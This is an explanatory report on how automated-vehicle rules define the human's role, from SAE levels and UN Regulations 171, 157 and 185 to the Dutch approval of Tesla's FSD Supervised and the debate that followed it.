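# Driver supervision and transparency requirements for automated road vehicles

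## The person's role at each level of automation

Driving automation is hardware and software that continuously does part or all of the driving, unlike automatic emergency braking, which acts only for a moment. Carmakers and taxi operators offer it in several forms, and the person in the car has a different job in each. Two people riding with their hands off the wheel may therefore have different responsibilities.

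When a Ford is on a motorway with BlueCruise switched on, the car steers and controls its speed, and the driver may let go of the wheel under certain conditions, as Autotypos' *Τα «επίπεδα» που θα αλλάξουν δραματικά τον τρόπο που οδηγάμε* describes. BlueCruise is a supervised system, so the person is still driving and must watch the road the whole time and correct the car as soon as it does something wrong.

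Where local law allows it, a person in a slow motorway queue can read while a Mercedes-Benz with Drive Pilot active drives itself. Drive Pilot is an automated driving system (ADS), software that performs the whole driving task within set conditions, so nobody needs to watch the road. Bug's *Zašto razvoj autonomne vožnje preskače s razine 2 na razinu 4?* reports that such systems were limited to about 60 km/h when they launched and can be used only on certain stretches of motorway or in slow traffic. The person is a fallback user, who may look away from the road but must stay awake, stay in the seat and take over when the system signals.

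The last person is in the back of a Waymo taxi with nobody in the front. An automated driving system (ADS) is driving here too, but this person is a passenger and has no duty to watch anything or take over.

The usual terms for these differences come from SAE International, an association of engineers. Its standard J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. BlueCruise is at Level 2 and Drive Pilot at Level 3. Waymo's cars are the standard example of Level 4, as in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation, what does it take* (Božović, 2026).

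### The parts of the driving task

The levels only make sense once driving has been broken into pieces. SAE International sets aside the strategic decisions (whether to travel, when, where to and by which route), since a passenger in a taxi makes those too. The real-time work that remains is the driving task, or "dynamic driving task" in the standard. It has six parts:

- steering
- speeding up and slowing down
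- watching the road, which means detecting, recognising and classifying objects and events, and preparing to respond
- carrying out the response
- planning manoeuvres, such as when to overtake
- making the vehicle noticeable to others, with lights, horn, signals and gestures

SAE International counts drivers of ordinary cars as watching the road if they check the scene often enough to drive competently, even if they also read signs and tune the radio. Designers of driver-monitoring cameras therefore have to decide how long a glance away is too long.

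The standard separates the six parts of the driving task from the fallback, which is the response when the system fails or is about to leave the conditions it can handle. A person or the system must then either continue driving or bring the vehicle to a safe stop (a "minimal risk condition"). SAE International makes this distinction because a system that drives well in normal operation may be unable to handle its own failure. In one of its examples, a Level 3 system for traffic jams reaches a crash scene and issues a takeover request, and the person steers around the wreckage. In another, a Level 4 vehicle in a city centre has a fault, turns on its hazard lights, parks on the shoulder and summons help by itself.

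A system's operating conditions, or "operational design domain", are the roads, speeds, weather, times of day and other limits within which its maker designed it to work. They can be very narrow. SAE International gives the example of a vehicle that drives only on one military base, in daylight, at up to 25 mph. The vehicle must be within all the limits at once, so a system designed for motorways in fair weather is outside its operating conditions on a motorway in heavy snow.

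Makers design Level 3 and Level 4 systems so that they enforce their own operating conditions and do not engage outside them. The standard does not assume this of Level 1 and Level 2 systems, and leaves the driver to judge whether it is appropriate to switch the system on. The driver of a supervised system may therefore need to know more about its limits than the user of a more automated one.

### Who does what

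The table shows how work is divided while the system is active. Its three middle columns follow SAE International's standard, but the last column does not, because the standard describes its roles as "technical rather than legal".

| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road and responds | Who acts when the system fails or reaches its limits | Who is legally the driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
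| 0: no driving automation | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| 1: driver assistance | System does one, person does the other | Person | Person | Person |
| 2: partial | System | Person | Person, immediately | Person |
| 3: conditional | System | System | Fallback user, normally after a takeover request | Depends on national or state law |
| 4: high | System | System | System | Depends on national or state law |
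| 5: full | System | System | System | Depends on national or state law |

Systems at Levels 1 to 4 operate only under limited conditions. A Level 5 system would have to drive on any road and in any weather that a typically skilled driver could manage.

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the international rule for supervised systems, states that a Level 2 system assists the driver and never replaces them, so the driver remains responsible for control in countries that apply the regulation. From Level 3 upwards, the person's technical role no longer determines their legal role. A legislature could treat the person in the driver's seat as the driver even while software does all the driving, or it could place the duty on a company.

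### Why the line falls between Levels 2 and 3

A good Level 2 system and a Level 3 system may look the same to a passenger. Both keep the car in its lane, brake for traffic and perhaps overtake, but they differ in who is responsible for noticing hazards. A Level 2 system is designed to detect only some objects and events, and the driver has to notice the rest. If a mattress falls off a lorry and the system does not recognise it, the driver has to. At Level 3, the manufacturer has undertaken that the system will handle whatever can reasonably be expected within its operating conditions, so the person may stop watching the road.

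SAE International uses the terms monitoring and receptivity to distinguish the person's role at Level 2 from the role at Level 3. A Level 2 driver monitors, which means looking for trouble without waiting for an alert. A Level 3 fallback user only has to be receptive, in the way that a person can hear a telephone ring without listening for it. The fallback user must respond to a takeover request, and must also notice an obvious mechanical failure, such as a burst tyre, even if no request comes.

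The step from Level 3 to Level 4 is also important because it removes the person from the fallback. A Level 3 system keeps driving for at least several seconds after a takeover request, and some can reach a safe stop unaided when, for example, there is a clear shoulder, but they cannot guarantee one in every case. If the fallback user never responds, some vehicles stop in the lane with the hazard lights on as a last resort. A Level 4 system has to be able to reach a safe stop without anyone's help, so the person on board can sleep. Still, the boundary between Level 2 and Level 3 determines whether a person has to watch the road at all, and most of the rules on driver attention depend on it.

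Moving to Level 3 is also expensive for carmakers. Bug explains that a supervised system doesn't need a full set of duplicate parts because the driver is the backup, whereas Level 3 requires extra sensors, parallel computers and backup braking and steering. This gives carmakers a reason to keep adding abilities to systems below Level 3. Vezess' *Érdekes döntést hozott az ENSZ, a magyar autósokat is érintheti* (2026) reports on supervised systems, known in the trade as "Level 2++", that may start a lane change or an overtaking manoeuvre without the driver's prompting. They legally remain Level 2, and the driver is responsible for a crash or an offence that results from a manoeuvre the system chose. Experts whom Vezess cites think this dangerously blurs the border between assistance and automation.

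### A level is a design decision

According to SAE International, the levels describe different divisions of work between the person and the system, and do not rank systems by merit or technical sophistication. Airport shuttles on fenced tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, because almost nothing unexpected can get in their way. A Level 3 system that can handle open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to build.

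Nor can anyone find out a system's level by testing it. The maker assigns the level, and the assignment expresses what the maker designed the system and the person to do. A few consequences follow that may seem odd at first:

- A prototype designed for Level 4 is still Level 4 while a test driver supervises it.
- A Level 5 system does not drop to Level 4 because it meets one road it cannot manage.
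- A fallback user who falls asleep is still the fallback user, and a driver who ignores the road is still the driver.
- There is no Level 2.5, and "Level 2++" has no place in the standard either.

The level also applies to the active function rather than to the car. One vehicle could offer adaptive cruise control at Level 1, motorway assistance at Level 2, a traffic-jam system at Level 3 and automated parking at Level 4, all in one trip and with much of the same hardware. The person's role would then change several times during a commute, and they would have only the displays and their memory of the manual to tell which role applies. An obvious hazard is mode confusion, a mistaken belief about which system is active or who is in control.

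The public can learn from a system's automation level what the person is supposed to do, but not whether people do it or whether the system is safe if they do. At Level 2, a better system can even lead to less supervision, because it gives the driver fewer reminders that supervision is necessary. UNECE warns in the introduction to Regulation 171 that drivers are more likely to trust a better system and supervise it less over time, which is usually called over-reliance.

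### Who checks the vehicle, and when

Countries differ on whether an authority examines a vehicle before or after it goes on sale. Under type approval, the method used in Europe and Japan, the maker submits a vehicle type to an approval authority, which permits its sale only after verifying that it meets the rules. The maker then certifies that each vehicle it builds matches the approved type. These definitions come from a 1958 UN treaty, published in English in Officiële Bekendmakingen's *Overeenkomst betreffende het aannemen van eenvormige technische eisen voor wielvoertuigen*. Under the treaty, countries that apply a given UN regulation accept each other's approvals under it without further tests (mutual recognition). The Vehicle Certification Agency's *UNECE Type Approval* explains, for instance, that an approval from Britain's authority counts in all the other countries that apply the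 same regulation.

The United States uses self-certification, in which the maker declares that its vehicles comply with the federal safety standards and no authority checks them first. When a tow truck builder wrote in November 1971 about the approval of some lamps, the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), replied that it does not "approve" vehicles and that conformity is the maker's responsibility. NHTSA checks vehicles later, and its *OVSC Mission* describes random tests of new vehicles. Its *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026) sets out the makers' duty to report safety defects and provide a remedy.

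Under type approval, an authority can ask how a system keeps its driver attentive before the car is sold. Under self-certification, a manufacturer certifies only to existing standards. If none covers a feature, the regulator has to rely on its powers to act on defects and on what it learns from crashes.

WP.29, the vehicle forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), writes international vehicle rules. In June 2026 it adopted common rules for ADS, including UN Regulation 185. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that officials expect them to take effect in January 2027. WP.29 had to adopt the rules under both the 1958 treaty and a 1998 agreement without mutual recognition, because the United States, Canada and China are outside the earlier treaty. NHTSA sets and enforces the American standards. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates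 serious American crashes and makes recommendations, but it cannot compel a carmaker or NHTSA to follow them. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), an independent group in Brussels with no official powers, presses for safer road rules.

### Four audiences for transparency

Calls for "transparency" about automated vehicles can mean quite different things, depending on who is to receive the information.

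The driver needs to know which system is active, what it cannot handle and what to do next. SAE International expects manufacturers to explain this in owner's manuals and similar material. UNECE requires manufacturers of supervised systems to provide educational material, but acknowledges that neither the regulation nor an approval authority can guarantee that drivers read or understand it. It also wants manufacturers to avoid marketing terms that national authorities have judged misleading.

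A pedestrian at a crossing often looks for a nod or a wave from the driver. These gestures are part of the driving task, so an ADS needs some substitute for them. One proposal is a lamp that shows when an ADS is driving. Work on these marker lamps was still unfinished in June 2026, according to WP.29 documents that GlobalAutoRegs collects.

Regulators need evidence they can audit, both before and after sale. The June 2026 rules require ADS makers to monitor and report performance on the road and to install equipment that stores safety data, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*.

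Most members of the public share the road with these vehicles without having chosen to. They need figures that outsiders can check, and a file that satisfies a regulator may never reach them. The data are incomplete even where governments collect them. *Waymo's Driverless Cars Crash Less than Humans* (Walford, 2026) reports a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, which found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers but that the federal system for monitoring automated vehicles needs improvement. Europe has no common database of crashes involving automated vehicles, according to Vezess.

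### Four views of the human's role

People who accept these definitions still disagree about what the person's job should be. Supporters of the supervising driver say a person should watch the road at all times, because no system on sale handles everything and a human can catch what it misses. Supporters of takeover on request would let the person do something else while an ADS drives, as long as they remain available as a backup. Those who want no human monitor on board argue that the vehicle should reach a safe stop by itself, because an inattentive person is an unreliable backup. Others would keep the driver at the controls, with automation assisting, arguing that people pay attention to driving when they are doing it.

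Much of the disagreement is about facts. The disputed questions include whether people can watch a system that rarely errs and take over in time when it does, whether cameras and other driver monitoring systems can keep them attentive, and whether airline pilots' experience with automation applies to ordinary motorists. People also disagree about whether the names, manuals and displays of driving automation systems make clear what drivers have to do, and whether crash records are good enough to show which design is safer.

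## The case for a supervising driver

Makers of supervised systems and the authorities that approve them start from the observation that people and software make different mistakes. Bocharov (2021), in a presentation on the UN's vehicle rules, named speeding, following too closely, disengagement from driving, human limitations and wrong judgement as key contributors to road crashes. Software that keeps a steady speed and distance doesn't get tired or impatient, so it could prevent some of these crashes. It also has failings that most people don't, such as trouble with a road layout unlike any in its training data, and an attentive driver can step in when that happens.

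Some invented figures illustrate how much a driver and an automated system could gain from each other. Suppose a driver alone misses one dangerous situation in 1,000 and the system alone misses one in 100. If the driver watches just as closely while the system drives, and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only one situation in 100,000. But if the driver relaxes and catches only four in five of the system's misses, the pair will miss one in 500, which is worse than the driver alone. On these figures, the driver has to catch nine in ten of the system's misses for the pair to do as well as the driver alone. The two may also miss the same situations, since low sun can dazzle a camera and a driver at the same moment.

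Supporters also argue that the benefits arrive early, because a system that relies on a driver can go on sale while it still has gaps for the driver to cover. UNECE applies this reasoning to traffic law in the introduction to UN Regulation 171. Traffic rules differ so much between countries that a system may not manage to obey all of them, and UNECE treats the driver's continued involvement as compensating for this. Carmakers can also send new software to cars that people already own. In June 2026 Finland had about 6,500 Teslas with suitable hardware, though they made up only 0.24% of the country's cars, according to the Finnish transport agency Traficom (2026). Traficom thinks the system often makes safer decisions than a human driver and reacts faster in many situations, and it does not dispute the safety benefits that Tesla advertises.

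Keeping a supervising driver also keeps the law simple. Because the driver is responsible throughout, nobody has to establish after a crash whether a takeover request came in time.

The driver may not always be able to meet that responsibility. Traficom pointed out that a driver with hands off the wheel has to take hold of it before steering, perhaps while the system is turning it, and that the unusual steering wheels in some Teslas could make this harder. Where the system reacts faster than a person, the driver also has to anticipate its mistakes, because by the time they happen it may be too late to respond. Traficom nevertheless describes the driver's monitoring and intervention as the main way of managing the system's risks.

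### The Dutch approval of FSD Supervised

RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, applied this reasoning when it approved Tesla's FSD ("Full Self-Driving") Supervised on 10 April 2026. The system has since been renamed Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. It steers, brakes, accelerates, handles junctions and changes lanes, in cities and on motorways, and the driver may take their hands off the wheel. In Reuters' *Dutch regulator to seek EU approval for Tesla's self-driving software* (2026), RDW's head of type approvals, Bernd van Nieuwenhoven, stressed that the system is driver assistance, despite the name "Full Self-Driving".

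Existing rules did not allow all of this. Traficom lists the departures:

- The driver may let go of the wheel on any type of road, whereas existing law allows this only on motorways.
- The car may adapt its speed to other traffic when the speed limit it has detected is uncertain or inaccurate.
- A single piece of software does the driving end to end, while parts of the law assume separate functions working in parallel.

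RDW therefore used Article 39 of the EU's type-approval regulation, an exemption for new technology that conflicts with established requirements. The applicant must show that the technology is at least as safe as those requirements would make it. Such an approval is at first valid only in the country that grants it. Ford's BlueCruise came to Europe under the same exemption.

When it announced the decision, RDW said it had examined the system for more than a year and a half, on its test track and on public roads. It argued that FSD Supervised supports the driver more than other assistance systems because it takes over more of the driving. Sensors check whether the driver's eyes are on the road and whether the hands are free to take the wheel at once. Drivers who do not pay attention get warnings, and those who keep ignoring the road temporarily lose the use of the system. RDW concluded that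 this strict monitoring made the system "safer than other driver assistance systems".

RDW gave more detail in June, after the responsible minister had answered questions in the Dutch parliament. According to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, its own testing took more than 3,000 hours and included more than 1,000 test runs, some of them in busy cities or extreme weather. RDW also used data from 1.8 million kilometres of driving with the system in Europe. It compared test vehicles that had FSD Supervised with recent Teslas that did not, and its data experts checked Tesla's statistics. By then RDW described the system as "at least as safe as" other driver assistance systems, a weaker claim than the one it made in April and closer to what Article 39 requires.

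The comparison is the strongest part of RDW's evidence, because the cars without FSD Supervised also met current European safety rules. Its weakness is that test vehicles may differ from customers' cars in where they go and who drives them. In Finland, for instance, the maker's own drivers ran the trials. Someone whose job is to watch the system probably watches it more closely than an owner who has used it for six months.

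RDW added that nearly 40,000 Teslas with the system had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands since the approval "without any relevant incidents", or roughly 600 km per car. RDW did not define a relevant incident. Even if there were none, the true rate could be as high as one in 8 million kilometres, at 95% confidence. The record makes frequent serious failures unlikely, but it provides almost no evidence about fatal crashes, which ordinary drivers have much less often than once every 8 million kilometres.

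### From switching on to lockout

UN Regulation 171, in force since 22 September 2024, sets out in detail what supervision means in practice. Much of it concerns how the system keeps the driver involved, and it also has provisions on manuals, marketing and reporting. CLEPA, the association of European parts suppliers, contributed to the regulation and welcomed it.

The system is off at the start of every trip, and only a deliberate action by the driver switches it on. It may then assist only if the driver is in the seat with the belt fastened and the system can monitor the driver's attention. It must also have detected no safety-relevant fault and no sign that it is outside its operating conditions. The car's emergency braking and its lane-departure warning or prevention must be working too.

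The system monitors both hands and gaze. It treats drivers as manually disengaged when they let go of the wheel, and as visually disengaged when they look away from every area that matters for driving at that moment. The manufacturer defines these areas but cannot include the dashboard or instrument panel. Mütze (2024), who works for ETSC, explains in *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving* that ETSC proposed this exclusion so that long looks at a touchscreen would trigger a warning.

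To count as attentive again, the driver has to look back at a relevant area for as long as the situation requires, and for at least 200 milliseconds. Manufacturers also have to deal with repeated short glances away, for example by warning at once, because a driver could otherwise satisfy the system by glancing back every few seconds. UNECE acknowledges that such monitoring detects only physical signs. This monitoring cannot directly detect when a driver is looking at the road but thinking about something else.

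A hands-on request is a visual signal to hold the wheel, and an eyes-on request normally combines a visual signal with a sound or vibration. If the driver doesn't respond, the system must escalate either request with a sound or vibration. It must not start a manoeuvre such as a lane change while it is warning an inattentive driver.

A **direct control alert** instructs the driver to take over the steering, or both steering and speed, immediately and without assistance. It resembles a takeover request, but the driver was already supposed to be watching.

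If the driver still does not react, the system treats them as unavailable and brings the car to a safe stop. On a motorway, a system that can propose or start lane changes must also be able to move the car towards a slower lane or the emergency lane where that is possible and safe.

A manufacturer has to lock a persistently inattentive driver out of the system for the rest of the trip. The minimum standard is lenient, since the lockout is compulsory only after more than one automatic stop response. A driver could ignore every warning until the car began to stop, and the regulation would still let them use the system again. Even a locked-out driver can switch the car off and start a new trip. Manufacturers may be stricter than the regulation requires.

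### How far the car travels before each warning

The original text sets a deadline for most of these steps at speeds above 10 km/h. The distances below assume a speed of 130 km/h, or 36.1 metres per second. A driver whose hands are off the wheel but whose eyes are on the road may get up to five seconds longer before the first hands-on request.

| Latest point for each step | Eyes off the road | Hands off the wheel | Hands off, eyes on the road |
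|---|---|---|---|
| First request | 5 s, 181 m | 5 s, 181 m | 10 s, 361 m |
| Escalated request | 8 s, 289 m | 15 s, 542 m | 20 s, 722 m |
| Direct control alert | 13 s, 469 m | No time set | No time set |
| Start of the stopping response | 18 s, 650 m | 25 s, 903 m | 30 s, 1,083 m |

If a driver starts reading a message at 130 km/h, the car may travel 181 metres before the first signal and 289 metres before the warning intensifies. The system has to issue a direct control alert by 469 metres and start the stopping response by 650 metres. Braking at a gentle 2 m/s² would then take another 18 seconds and 326 metres, so the car would stop nearly a kilometre from where the driver looked down.

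These are upper limits, and a manufacturer may warn sooner, skip steps or begin with a stronger warning. The system continues to steer and to brake for what it detects, but the driver is the only safeguard against hazards it fails to detect.

Mütze considers the limits a clear improvement on the older rules for steering equipment, UN Regulation 79, which require only a check for hands on the wheel. Under those rules, the first warning may come after 15 seconds and a sound after 30, and the system need not switch itself off for a minute, in which a car at 120 km/h travels two kilometres. But Mütze objects to the five seconds that Regulation 171 allows for looking away. A separate EU rule on distraction warnings normally sets a limit of 3.5 seconds above 50 km/h and allows 1.5 seconds more only in exceptional situations. Mütze would prefer two seconds, citing a 2006 study of everyday driving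 in which longer glances at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash.

That study predates supervised systems, so the doubling may not apply to a car that can brake for itself. Still, the five-second limit is the same in towns as on motorways, and in towns it is hard to defend. At 50 km/h a car travels 69 metres in five seconds, which could easily take it over a pedestrian crossing.

### Hands off, and manoeuvres the system starts

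The original Regulation 171 requires drivers to command or confirm every manoeuvre and to keep their hands on the wheel, except for the few seconds before the system prompts them to put their hands back. Its paragraphs on hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres are placeholders marked "Reserved". The later 01 and 02 series of amendments cover both.

GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024) summarises the 01 series as allowing systems to start manoeuvres, leave out hands-on requests, or both. This means an authority can now approve hands-off assistance for motorways. Without hands-on requests, gaze is the main thing left to monitor.

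According to ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), the 02 series goes further by letting the system start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation, hands-off on motorways and hands-on on all other roads, including city streets. The series also strengthens the monitoring and warning requirements, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026).

| Version | Driver's hands | Who may start a manoeuvre | Status in December 2026 |
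|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | On the wheel | Driver, by command or confirmation | In force since 22 September 2024 |
| 01 series | May be off on motorways | Also the system, on motorways | In force since 26 September 2025 |
| 02 series | May be off on motorways | Also the system, on all roads | Adopted, not yet in force |

UN amendments take effect after a waiting period. The United Nations (2025) notified countries of the 01 series in March 2025, and it became binding six months later because no country applying the regulation had objected. Government representatives adopted the 02 series in June 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*, 2026). According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of a 17 November status report, most pending amendments will probably take effect on 28 January 2027.

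In May 2026 the carmakers' international association, OICA, proposed extending hands-off driving to "highway-like" roads. These have at least two lanes, a speed limit of 80 km/h or more, a physical barrier between directions, and no junctions or marked pedestrian crossings at road level (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Pedestrians and cyclists could legally use these roads, unlike motorways. The task force that drafts the amendments asked for guidance on the idea and planned to pause its work until it received concrete proposals.

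Norway and China voiced doubts about the 02 series at the UN working party on automated vehicles in January 2026. China's representative questioned why the regulation changed so often. He or she also asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and whether there had been any evaluations, surveys or feedback before the new amendments. Norway's representative asked much the same. Norway welcomed the better driver monitoring but feared that combining hands-off driving with manoeuvres the system starts would bring supervised systems too close to automated ones.

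The chair of the task force replied that each phase of its work added new uses and was not meant to fix safety deficiencies in earlier versions. The working party's chair said that the regulation, like any other, was expected to improve safety, and that data from all delegations would be welcome. Neither chair supplied the evidence China had asked for, but the working party adopted the draft anyway. WP.29, its parent body, decides on such amendments by a qualified majority of the 1958 treaty countries that vote (European Commission, 2025), so Norway could not have blocked the draft alone. China is outside the treaty and had no vote.

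Norway's objection is a serious problem for supporters of the supervising driver. In the original design, the driver took part in every manoeuvre, which gave them a reason to keep following the traffic. A driver who neither steers nor decides when to overtake has no task except watching.

### ETSC's questions to RDW

FSD Supervised goes beyond even the 02 series, since it allows hands-off driving in cities. Six days after the Dutch approval, Frank Mütze sent RDW nine questions, published as ETSC's *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026). ETSC could not reconcile RDW's statement about a positive contribution to road safety with existing research. It cited Insurance Institute for Highway Safety research that found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. ETSC argued that any benefit would have to be additional to that of automatic emergency braking and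 lane-keeping, which are compulsory in new EU cars.

RDW's explanation in June responded to the parliamentary debate and does not mention ETSC, but it covers some of the same points. RDW's comparison with Teslas that lacked FSD Supervised is the right sort of evidence on added benefit, but RDW has not published the results. It says that manufacturers' commercially sensitive information limits what it can disclose. RDW is clearer about monitoring after approval, saying that Tesla has to report every month instead of once a year.

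ETSC also asked about two American investigations, one into whether the system detects when glare or something else impairs its cameras, and the other into traffic violations such as running red lights. RDW had already written in April that the American and European versions of the software are not comparable. That is a good reason not to apply American crash figures directly to Europe, but it does not show whether the European version handles glare better.

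Several of the questions have no public answer:

- How does the system establish that the driver's hands are available, and what happens if the driver is holding a phone?
- How much does hands-off driving slow a driver's reactions?
- Did RDW specifically test the system at night?
- How did RDW assess over-reliance that builds up over weeks or months of use?

The question about over-reliance is the most relevant to the case for a supervising driver. Test runs can measure how often a system errs, but RDW also needs to know how often ordinary owners will catch those errors once they are used to the system.

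### Which countries have accepted the approval

Other EU countries may recognise the Dutch approval individually before the EU as a whole decides. Shahan (2026), in *Tesla's Level 2++ Supervised Full Self-Driving Approved In Belgium*, reports that Lithuania, Estonia and Denmark did so early, and that Belgium followed in June, subject to some tests. Cook, in *Tesla's driver-assist system wins provisional approval ahead of EU-wide vote*, counts twelve countries including the Netherlands. The others are Croatia, Czechia, Finland, Latvia, Slovakia, Slovenia and most recently Italy, the first large member state to join. The twelve countries have close to 30% of the EU's population.

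ETSC also objects to the approval procedure. In *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026), it complained that an unelected committee, meeting behind closed doors, could open cities and rural roads across Europe to hands-off driving based on one national approval. Representatives of the member states sit on the committee and vote by weighted qualified majority. Under the EU's usual threshold of 55% of member states with 65% of the population, the twelve could not win the vote alone.

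Traficom expected the vote in October 2026. Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reported in late November that the discussion had moved to 15 December, and ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) describes a vote on that date as possible. If the European Commission authorises the exemption, it has to adapt the ordinary rules to the new technology, which Traficom expects to take about two years. Any manufacturer, not only Tesla, could then use the technology.

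The system originally let a driver set a margin of up to 50% above the speed limit it detected, so a car could do 45 km/h in a 30 km/h zone. The original Regulation 171 forbids a default margin of this kind. Tesla justified the margin by saying that the system sometimes misreads the limit, and that a car keeping strictly to it could disrupt faster traffic. Traficom replied that the margin also made deliberate speeding possible. In November RDW approved Tesla's request to cut the margin to 10%, Afonso (2026) reports in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*. The margin now also returns to zero whenever the car starts, according to UA.News' *Tesla limits speeding for driver-assistance system in Europe*.

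A further update made the supervision stricter. UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring* reports that drivers now receive warnings sooner and must hold the wheel at speeds above 130 km/h, where such speeds are legal. Distraction during a manoeuvre now counts as a full violation.

Supporters of type approval can cite these changes as proof that authorities keep some control over a product after approving it. Their position is harder to defend given that RDW had originally approved the 50% margin and that nearly 40,000 Dutch cars had the system by the summer.

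### China and the United States

China's representative told the UN working party in January 2026 that the country was following Regulation 171 closely while developing a corresponding national standard for supervised systems. Two related standards cover parking, one for systems that assist a driver and one for systems that park by themselves. In May, Chinese experts expected the first to be approved by the end of 2026 and the second in early 2027. A binding Chinese standard would matter to carmakers everywhere because of the size of the market, and would give regulators a second set of requirements to compare with the UN's.

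The United States has no federal performance standard for supervised systems. No federal rule limits how long a driver may look away, requires a camera to track the driver's eyes, or requires the car to stop if the driver does not respond. Manufacturers decide these matters themselves, and NHTSA can act afterwards if it finds a safety defect. This is why the questions about glare and red lights are the subject of American investigations.

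Tesla's practice in Europe and the United States differs accordingly. While RDW was approving earlier warnings for European drivers, UA.News reported that Tesla had recently relaxed its reminders to American ones. Tesla has let American drivers take their hands off the wheel at any speed since 2024, when it switched to monitoring them by cabin camera. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told shareholders that the company would soon in effect allow drivers to text while the system was on, and later said that whether they could do so depended on the road situation. Texting at the wheel is illegal in 49 states, and under Tesla's terms the person texting would still be the driver.

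## The case for a driver who takes over on request

Drivers are still legally expected to watch the road while a supervised system steers, so those who text are dividing their attention. Supporters of takeover on request want to let drivers look away legally, but only in cars whose software monitors the road. UN Regulation 171, as published by EUR-Lex, likewise allows only an automated driving system (ADS) to release the driver from watching.

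Level 3 attracts buyers mainly because it frees up time. Someone who spends half an hour of each working day in motorway queues would get back about 110 hours a year if the car could drive through all of them. Makers also argue that Level 3 gives people a task they are better at, since answering an alarm is easier than watching a road where almost nothing goes wrong.

The person stays in the driver's seat to handle whatever the system cannot. A system that only drives on motorways must hand over when the motorway ends, and it may also meet roadworks or a police officer waving traffic onto the hard shoulder. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a British proposal for official guidance that would allow a system with a fallback user to hand over control when such an officer gives instructions. A manufacturer can then sell a car that drives itself in traffic jams before its software can interpret every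 hand signal.

### What UN Regulation 157 requires

The first international rule for approving an ADS was UNECE's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021), which covers automated lane keeping. The original text allows the system only in passenger cars, at up to 60 km/h, on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic, which in practice means motorways.

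The driver has to switch the system on deliberately, and it may start only if all of these conditions hold:

- The driver is in the seat with the belt fastened, and is available to take over.
- The system has passed its self-check and has no fault that affects safety.
- The data recorder is working.
- The road is of the right kind, and the weather and surroundings are suitable.

If any of them lapses, the system normally has to issue a takeover request at once. It also has to do so if the driver unbuckles the belt or leaves the seat for more than a second.

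Availability is a much weaker requirement than attention. The system checks for signs such as blinking, open eyes, deliberate movements of the head or body, and use of controls that only the driver can reach. It treats the driver as unavailable unless at least two such signs have each indicated availability within the last 30 seconds. When the driver is deemed unavailable, the system immediately gives a distinctive warning. If the driver does not respond suitably within 15 seconds, it issues a takeover request. Someone absorbed in a novel easily passes this test, as UNECE intended, because the test is meant to detect drivers who have fallen asleep, passed out or climbed into the back.

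A takeover request starts with a visual signal together with a sound or vibration, and shows a picture of hands on a steering wheel. It must escalate within four seconds and, unless the car is stationary, include by then a vibration or another signal the driver can feel. The car's own screens stop showing films or anything else unrelated to driving as soon as the request begins. That rule covers only on-board displays, so a phone or book can still distract the driver.

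The system continues to drive while it waits for the driver to respond. If the driver does not respond, it brings the car to a safe stop, starting no sooner than ten seconds after the request. For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the system must make the request early enough for the car to stop before reaching it. Driving for ten seconds at 60 km/h and then braking to a stop at 4 m/s², the normal limit for this manoeuvre, takes about 200 metres. At 130 km/h, it takes more than 500 metres.

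The ten-second minimum has one exception, which allows the car to begin stopping immediately after a severe failure of the car or the system. UNECE accepts that the system may then no longer meet the regulation's other requirements, and asks only that it aim to make a safe handover possible. Severe vehicle failures include a loss of power, failed brakes and a sudden loss of tyre pressure, which would also trouble a human driver. Severe system failures have to be very improbable. The exception is reasonable as engineering, since a car without working sensors can't be relied on to drive well for ten more seconds, but it means the person may get the least notice when the car is in the worst condition.

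WP.29 amended the regulation in 2022, and since January 2023 authorities have been able to approve systems that drive at up to 130 km/h and change lanes by themselves. A car at 130 km/h has nearly five times the kinetic energy it has at 60 km/h.

The next table shows what happens when a driver falls asleep. It assumes that the system uses all of the first two periods, begins to stop as soon as permitted and brakes at 4 m/s².

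| Step | Time since the last sign of availability | Distance at 60 km/h | Distance at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning that the driver seems unavailable | 30 s | 500 m | 1,083 m |
| Takeover request | 45 s | 750 m | 1,625 m |
| Start of the stop | 55 s | 917 m | 1,986 m |
| Standstill | 59 s at 60 km/h, 64 s at 130 km/h | 951 m | 2,149 m |

A supervised system has to start its stopping response within 18 seconds if the driver looks away. Regulation 157 can allow three times as long because the system is supposed to be able to drive by itself in the meantime, although nobody else is watching the road if it misses something.

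### The two classes in UN Regulation 185

Regulation 157 deals with one function on one type of road. UN Regulation 185 and its counterpart, Global Technical Regulation 26, cover automated driving in general, for cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheelers. WP.29 adopted both on 24 June 2026.

The new texts divide ADS features into two classes. An ADSF-1 needs a fallback user who resumes control on request, while an ADSF-2 is designed to work without one (AUTOCRYPT, *The UN GTR for ADS*, 2026). The first class corresponds roughly to Level 3 and the second to Levels 4 and 5. If the fallback user of an ADSF-1 is missing or does not respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a safe stop, called a "mitigated risk condition".

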